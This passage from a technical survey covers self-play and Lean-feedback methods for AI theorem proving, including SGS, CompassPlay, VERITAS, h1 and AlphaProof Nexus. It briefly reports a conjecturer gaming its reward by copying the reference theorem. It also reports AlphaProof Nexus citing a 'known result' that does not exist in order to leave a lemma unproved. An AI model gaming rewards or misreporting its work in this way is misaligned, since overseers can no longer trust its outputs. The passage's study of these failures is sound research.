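Bailey and colleagues ran SGS for 200 rounds on 3,323 machine-translated problems. The best baseline trained only on accepted proofs of problems that the model solved in at most half its attempts, which is close to expert iteration. This baseline left 1,346 problems unsolved after 4 million generations. SGS solved nearly 10% of those, though it used 8 million generations. A fitted curve puts the limit of SGS about 7% above the baseline's. SGS overtook STP after about 1 million generations.

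After 6.3 million generations, SGS had solved more of these problems than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. This doesn't show that the small model had become the better prover, because its total counts every problem solved during training, which used an average of about 1,900 generations per problem, including attempts at the synthetic ones.

Removing parts of the system gives a better idea of what the conjectures contributed:

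| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system | Fitted limit of 67.1% |
| No guide | Fitted limit of 65.5% |
| No further training for the conjecturer | Better than the baseline, worse than the two above |
| No guide, and no unsolved problem to read | No better than the baseline |

The gap between the top two rows is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the fit, about 1.1 points, but the conjectures were very different. After about 4 million generations, the conjecturer without a guide began to write long conclusions of the form "A or B or C". These eventually made up over 80% of its output, compared with under 10% of the original problems. Such a statement can have a low success rate because the prover has to work out which part to prove. This conjecturer produced more solvable problems than the full system did, but they helped less with the targets.

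The untrained conjecturer had the opposite problem, because the prover soon learned to solve most of its conjectures. Bailey and colleagues compare this version to AlphaProof's test-time training, in which a fixed Gemini model writes the variants.

The prover also has to keep some variety in its attempts. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, it began to solve each problem either almost always or almost never. The conjecturer then earned hardly any reward, and self-play did no better than training the prover alone.

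*GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains the problem writer and the prover as adversaries, and *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) applies self-play to programs that come with a proof of correctness. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies self-play in which programs check the answers. It reports that removing the filter on new tasks caused irreversible collapse under every reward it tested. The filter is therefore still needed even when the checker is reliable.

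### What difficulty scores miss

A low success rate can mean that a problem needs a new idea, but it can also mean that the statement is long or confusing. Minimo's probability score has the same weakness, because a long proof gets a low probability even if every step repeats the same simplification.

An example of a conjecture in Dong and Ma's appendix looks difficult for this reason. It assumes that a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, and half of its conclusion is

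$$\frac{1}{(a+b+c)^2}+\frac{1}{(b+c+a)^2}+\frac{1}{(c+a+b)^2}\ge\frac34$$

Every denominator equals 1, so this only says that 3 ≥ 3/4.

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty score with an estimate of how much a problem would help. It compares two gradients, which give the direction in which training on a proof would change the prover's parameters. One comes from a proof of the new conjecture and the other from a proof of a reference theorem. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

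$$r=\frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\|g_{\text{new}}\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

A value near 1 means that training on the conjecture should also help with the reference theorem. A conjecture qualifies for the reward only if the prover solves it in some but not all attempts.

In Lean, the conjecturer could see the reference theorem, so the easiest way to get a high score was to copy it. By round 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near copies. The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J measures the overlap between the conjecture and the reference theorem, from 0 (no shared symbols) to 1 (complete overlap). This kept near copies below 0.5% in later rounds.

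After 150 rounds on the 3,323 SGS problems, the corrected method had solved 2,031, slightly more than the 2,010 solved with a reward based only on difficulty. It reached 2,010 with 40% fewer GPU-hours, but each method ran only once. Rewarding novelty without the gradient comparison did worse than rewarding difficulty, so a problem isn't useful just because it differs from existing ones.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) explain why even a growing number of provable theorems can be misleading. They model theorems as a network, linking two theorems if any prover would have similar success on both. They assume that a prover trained on a set of theorems learns to prove most theorems of that kind, and that the conjecturer moves to neighboring theorems. If at least a fixed share of the links from every finite group of theorems leads outside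 the group, the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

But a prover can achieve that growth by learning endless variations of the same arithmetic exercise. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within τ steps of something the prover can prove:

$$K_\tau=\{x' : \operatorname{dist}(x,x')\le\tau \text{ for some provable } x\}$$

Two provers may each prove six theorems, but if one prover's six are all in the same cluster, it has fewer new theorems within reach. The number of new theorems within reach describes the goal better than a success rate does, but using it requires a good measure of distance between theorems.

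### Do the gains carry over to human problems?

Some do. To test this without practice on miniF2F or ProofNet problems during self-play, Dong and Ma ran 24 rounds on LeanWorkbook and the model's own conjectures. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the results changed as follows:

| | miniF2F-test | ProofNet-test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.3% | 21.0% |
| After self-play | 61.1% | 23.1% |

The gain was much larger on miniF2F, whose school-level contest problems are closer to LeanWorkbook than ProofNet's undergraduate exercises are. Some of that gain came from practice on LeanWorkbook itself. Gains were only 2 to 3 points in the retraining experiment, which better isolates the effect of the proofs of conjectures.

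Bailey and colleagues and *CompassPlay* provide less evidence on this question in Lean because both measure success on the problems the prover practised on. *CompassPlay* does test transfer in another setting, where a model wrote and solved Python tasks. Rewarding difficult tasks raised the model's average coding score from 55.0% to 56.9% but left its mathematics score about the same (48.0% and 47.7%). The gradient reward, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference, raised the mathematics score to 50.4%. This pattern suggests that harder practice problems help mainly with the kind of task being practised, although the version without a reward for writing tasks ran only once.

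### How long do the runs keep improving?

Minimo ran for five rounds, and its gains were already shrinking in the last few. STP ran for 48 rounds in Lean and 58 in Isabelle, where its miniF2F score rose gradually. SGS was still making progress on problems that the baseline never solved after 8 million generations.

The fitted curve for SGS levels off at about 67% of its target problems, even though the conjecturer in self-play can always write another statement. Some of the remaining third may be impossible to prove, because the problems came from Goedel-Pset-v1, where mistranslations are common among the unsolved statements. Bailey and colleagues removed statements that a prover could disprove or that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable, but this filter can miss false statements. They also chose to keep vacuous theorems, because these are provable, so some of the problems that SGS solved may be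 vacuous.

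## What does the loop add now that general models write Lean?

Self-play and ordinary expert iteration both need a training run to produce a better prover. By 2026, general models such as Gemini, Claude and GPT could write enough Lean for a simpler method to work without further training. The model writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises the proof until Lean accepts it or the budget runs out.

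### Feedback without training

Expert iteration uses Lean's verdicts to select training data. Training on this data changes the model's parameters, so it can apply what it learned to the next theorem. A feedback loop instead puts the verdicts in the model's input and leaves its parameters unchanged. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested such a loop in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*. Before each new attempt, the model sees the problem, its last proof and the error that Lean reported. It can also get lemmas from a library search and notes on what has already failed. Because its parameters don't change, a model that needs three corrections to find the right lemma will probably need them again the next time.

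Li, Tian and Wang combined the two methods by training a prover on its own successful repairs. The maker of a "general" model may already have trained it on Lean.

### VERITAS: what each round of feedback adds

Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, measured how far feedback alone can take two inexpensive general models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Their system works in three stages:

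1. The model writes five complete proofs of each theorem, and Lean checks them.
2. If all five fail, a program keeps the steps before each error, along with the goal that Lean reports there. It also tries replacing the faulty step with standard automated tactics.
3. The model picks up from one of these verified beginnings and writes six ways to finish the proof. It can see the rejected attempts, Lean's messages and some lemmas that might help. This repeats for up to ten rounds.

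miniF2F includes the theorem that any number n above 10 that is both a square and a cube is at least 64. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote five proofs by contradiction that assumed n = t³ is below 64 and relied on the tactic `nlinarith` to show that t is below 4. Lean rejected all five at that step. In the next round, the model argued that if t were at least 4, t³ would be at least 4³ = 64, and Lean accepted the proof.

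These are the results on the 244 test problems of miniF2F:

| Stage | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Five complete proofs | 175 | 149 |
| Repairing them automatically | +10 | +17 |
| First round of new attempts | +15 | +20 |
| Later rounds | +12 | +16 |
| Total solved | 212 (86.9%) | 202 (82.8%) |
| Unsolved | 32 | 42 |

The automatic repairs needed no new output from the model. Ordinary expert iteration would have discarded those proofs, although they were one step from correct.

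When Acharya and colleagues hid the rejected attempts and Lean's error messages from the model, it solved only four or five fewer theorems. It could still continue from the verified beginnings of proofs.

Some of the gain may also come from making more attempts. At the first stage's average price, the money spent on the search would have paid for roughly 20 more attempts at a complete proof of each unsolved theorem. The main comparison doesn't include a run with those extra attempts in place of the search.

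Together, the four feedback methods in the study left 28 theorems unsolved with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 38 with GPT-6 Luna. Most were AMC or IMO problems, and a few may be false as formalized. VERITAS did much worse on 55 combinatorics problems from CombiBench, where Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 10 with five proof attempts per problem and 17 with the full method.

The miniF2F scores are close to those of Goedel-Prover-V2 with 32 attempts per problem, though the benchmark versions may differ. Running VERITAS on the whole benchmark cost $1.44 with one model and $2.25 with the other. A group that only wants to match the best open provers of 2025 therefore no longer has to train its own prover.

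### h1: a simple loop against elaborate ones

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) also trained no model. They asked whether general models need the elaborate workflows researchers had built around them, such as systems that plan a proof, divide it into lemmas and give each lemma to a separate agent. The "bitter lesson" in the paper's subtitle comes from an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem.

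In h1, the model edits a Lean file, and Lean returns errors and remaining goals after every edit. The model can also search mathlib and test code fragments. When it submits the file or runs out of turns, SafeVerify checks the proof against the original statement. If the check fails, a language model summarizes what worked and what didn't, and the prover continues from the current file with that summary. The prover determines the structure of the proof.

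Some of the comparisons were:

| Test | Model in h1 | Solved by h1 | Solved by the other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, 672 problems | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 | 597 (Goedel-Architect, a planning workflow) |
| FormalQualBench, 23 graduate-level theorems | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 10 (MerLean, a workflow that divides up proofs) |
| FATE-X, 100 advanced algebra problems | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43 | 34 (Leanstral 1.5, a specialized prover) |
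| 100 research conjectures with known solutions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64 | 50 (AlphaProof) |

Goedel-Architect and MerLean ran on the same models as h1, so those rows compare workflows. Goedel-Architect also used natural-language proofs as guidance and had four attempts per problem, but h1 did as well with one attempt and at a lower estimated cost ($1.08 per problem, versus $1.47).

The rows for Leanstral and AlphaProof compare h1 with published scores. They show that a general model in a good loop can beat a specialized prover, but not that specialized training is useless, because the systems differ in model, budget and training. To test whether specialized training helps, the researchers would have had to run h1 with the same model before and after training it on checked proofs.

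How many problems a simple loop solves depends heavily on its details. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while AxProverBase, another simple loop, solved 18. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 makes small edits. Without its search and testing tools, h1 solved 49.

The length of each working session mattered too. h1 solved 50 of the problems when it summarized after every turn, 72 when it summarized every ten turns, and 60 when it summarized every 200. The drop from 72 to 60 was probably because models work less well with very long inputs.

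Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 on 236 problems listed as open in Formal Conjectures, a collection of research conjectures in Lean, and the system settled eight. One concerned a sequence that starts 4, 16 and is defined using rounded division. GPT-5.6 Sol proved that from the fifth term on, the sequence follows the much simpler rule a(n) = 4a(n−1) − a(n−3) + a(n−4). Two of the eight statements had to be corrected first. The system also disproved a formal version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but that version was missing a hypothesis.

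They conclude that researchers should try a strong general model with efficient Lean feedback before designing a workflow for it. Their experiments support that advice well, with a few exceptions such as the MerLean result. But the advice is about how to run a model and doesn't address how its maker should train it.

### AlphaProof as a tool for Gemini

AlphaProof Nexus, the DeepMind system described by Tsoukalas and colleagues, provides more direct evidence about what a trained prover adds. Gemini 3.1 Pro plans the proof and writes a sketch in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the missing parts. It can send these parts to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report that it failed. Gemini inserts the proofs and uses the disproofs and failures to revise the plan.

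The full system runs several copies of this process, which share a database of sketches. Lean can't be used to compare how promising unfinished sketches are, so a cheaper Gemini model ranks seven at a time. The system converts the rankings into Elo ratings, as in chess, and mostly develops the highest-rated sketches while giving rarely tried ones some chance.

Erdős problem 125 shows how Gemini and AlphaProof divide the work. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums make up a positive share of the whole numbers, as measured by lower density. In one attempt, AlphaProof proved three of Gemini's four subgoals but not the central one. Gemini then broke that subgoal into simpler lemmas, and AlphaProof proved them all, which established that the lower density is zero.

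The full system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, at a few hundred dollars per solution. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had translated the OEIS conjectures into Lean, so the system first had to prove that each formal definition produced the correct opening terms of the sequence. People then reviewed the statements.

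On a sample of the unsolved problems, the system often moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the theorem. Telling it not to do this didn't help. In some sketches it also left a lemma unproved, claiming it was a known result when no such result existed. These attempts didn't count as solutions because Lean requires a complete proof.

To find out which parts mattered, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran simpler versions on the nine solved Erdős problems:

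| System | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Full system | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Lean feedback only | 9 of 9 |
| Smaller Gemini models with Lean feedback only | 0 of 9 |
| AlphaProof alone, by tree search | 0 of 9 |

So these problems required a strong general model but not AlphaProof, though AlphaProof seemed to make some proofs cheaper. Among the six problems with detailed results, adding it to the basic loop saved money on two, including problem 125, and made little difference on the other four. The basic loop cost two to five times as much as the full system on problems 125 and 138, but about half as much on the others.

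This comparison has limits. The team chose the nine problems because the full system had solved them, and never ran the basic loop on the other 344. They also ran AlphaProof with a small search budget and without its test-time training, because they preferred to spend the compute on Gemini. A longer AlphaProof run might have solved at least one problem.

Moalla and colleagues later tried h1 on the same six problems, again with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five of them, a single h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $121 per success, compared with 76% at $317 for the full DeepMind system. On problem 125, all 16 h1 attempts ended in Lean timeouts. Problem 125 is therefore the best candidate for a case where the full system's extra components help, though these include the shared database as well as AlphaProof.

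### Where the benchmarks stand

PutnamBench can no longer distinguish the best systems by the number of problems they solve:

| System | Solved (of 672) | Reported cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph, from Logical Intelligence | 672 | $74 |
| Humanfia, a simple loop with GPT-5.6 Sol | 672 | $44.50 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5, including extra attempts at two problems | 672 | $17.86 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5, first run | 670 | $9.17 |
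| Goedel-Architect with Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 642 | $5.80 |

The costs are only roughly comparable because the developers count failed attempts differently. Some of the last problems could be solved only after people corrected their statements. According to Logical Intelligence, Aleph alone found errors in 28 of the benchmark's statements, and PutnamBench accepted all its corrections. Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per solved problem, so it also relies heavily on feedback during an attempt.

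Progress with simple loops was fast. Around December 2025, the best recipe in G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025), a test of general coding agents, found 213 PutnamBench proofs, which would have placed third at the time. By October 2026, h1 had tripled this number with newer models and a better interface to Lean.

A newer benchmark, lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, still leaves room for improvement. It covers hard theorems that can mostly be stated with mathlib's existing definitions and usually have a known proof on paper. It checks submissions with comparator. Axiom Prover leads the undated standings with 264 solved problems, including Milnor's exotic 7-sphere, which has the same overall shape as the ordinary seven-dimensional sphere but a different notion of smoothness. ByteDance's Seed Prover led an earlier version of the standings with 45.

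Those rankings are weak evidence that specialized systems outperform general models. The organizers choose problems that are difficult for current public models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Developers also submit their own solutions, and the number solved doesn't reflect how much computation they used.

### What the developers disclose about training

Logical Intelligence says it fine-tuned Aleph to prove properties of computer code, then found that the prover was also good at competition mathematics. This is some evidence that specialized training carries over, but the company doesn't describe the training method or give results for the model before fine-tuning.

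Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes the company's prover as a "multi-agent ensemble". The prover solved all 12 problems of the 2025 competition, eight of them within the exam time. The paper lists the running time and token count for each problem; the first took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens. These figures don't show how Axiom trained its models.

ByteDance is more open about its approach to Seed-Prover 1.5, which Moalla and colleagues list among the provers trained to work with Lean's tools over many steps. This kind of training makes feedback more useful because the prover learns to use it well.

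The largest formalizations of 2026 provide little evidence about the value of training on checked proofs. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof show that teams of agents can produce enormous amounts of valid Lean, although there are doubts about what some large formalizations state. Moalla and colleagues call most frontier models "black boxes", and without the training details nobody outside the companies can separate the effect of training with a proof checker from the effect of using teams of agents.

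*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized all seven target theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in total. The commercial prover Aristotle, which has its own trained model, failed on both papers after tens of hours. But the systems also differ in other ways, including how they organize long projects, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

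### Better reasoning or training on proofs?

The strongest evidence for better general reasoning is that the same loop improves with newer models, without being redesigned for them. On FormalQualBench, h1 solved 9 theorems with Claude Opus 4.7, 13 with Opus 4.8 and 14 with GPT-5.6 Sol. On FATE-X, it solved 81 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro at $113 each and 90 with GPT-5.6 Sol at $38 each.

But a company may train its general model by rewarding it for Lean proofs that the checker accepts, in which case some of h1's improvement comes from training on checked proofs. This is quite plausible, since one of the formal verification specialists who bet on future exploits thinks companies are investing heavily in Lean as a source of rewards. Expert iteration may have moved from specialized provers into the training of general models.

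Training on checked proofs clearly helped small models in controlled experiments, which provide most of the evidence for it. Those experiments don't show how much it adds to a model that can already plan a long proof and correct its own mistakes. The AlphaProof Nexus results suggest that with models that capable, a separate trained prover mainly saves money, and only on some problems.

Whether such savings justify the training depends on how many problems people want to solve. If training costs T dollars and saves s dollars on each later problem, it pays for itself after

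$$N=\frac{T}{s}$$

problems. AlphaProof's translation and training would cost about $8.6 million at the price assumed earlier, so a saving of $10 per problem would pay it back after 860,000 problems. A small run such as REAP's 60 A100-days would cost about $2,900 at $2 per GPU-hour, and a saving of $1 per problem would pay that back after 2,900. The formula ignores any problems that only the trained model can solve, which could be worth far more than the savings.

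To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a capable model with fully known training data and no earlier rewards from a proof checker. They could then divide the same amount of extra compute among three copies:

- One copy trains on Lean proofs that the checker accepted.
- Another trains on reasoning in ordinary mathematics and code, without Lean's verdicts.
- The last gets no further training and spends its share on longer proof attempts.

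All three copies would use the same loop and tools on new problems whose formal statements experts had checked. The researchers would also need to test several budgets per problem. If the Lean-trained copy led only at small budgets, its training would mainly be a substitute for search. If it kept its lead over both other copies as the budget grew, that would be good evidence that training on checked proofs adds something that general reasoning and more feedback don't provide.
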